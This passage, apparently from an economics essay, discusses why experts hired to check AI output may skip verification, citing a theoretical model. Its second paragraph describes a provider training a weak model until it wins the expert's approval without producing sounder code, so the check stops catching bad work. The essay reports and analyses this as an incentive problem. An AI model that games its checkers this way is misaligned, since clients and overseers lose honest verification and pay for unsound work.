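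Like the back-checkers in Gujarat, the hired expert needs an incentive to inspect. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a worker responsible for checking AI output may rationally skip the check. Suppose the expert lets an AI tool do the inspection, and the tool is wrong 10% of the time. If the expert loses 20 from a missed error and the client loses 100, checking the tool's work saves the expert 2 on average and the client 10. An expert who would rather lose 3 than do the check will skip it, even though the client would be willing to pay for it.

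The provider can also learn what the expert looks for. In the coding example, suppose it trains the weak model until the expert approves 80% of its compiled code, although no more of that code is sound than before. The expert now approves 40% of the weak model's work overall and still approves 60% of the strong model's. To keep the strong model worthwhile for the provider, the client has to raise the payment from 12 to 30, which brings her total cost to 22 per task. It would be better for her to dismiss the expert and go back to paying for code that compiles, which costs her 16 per task.
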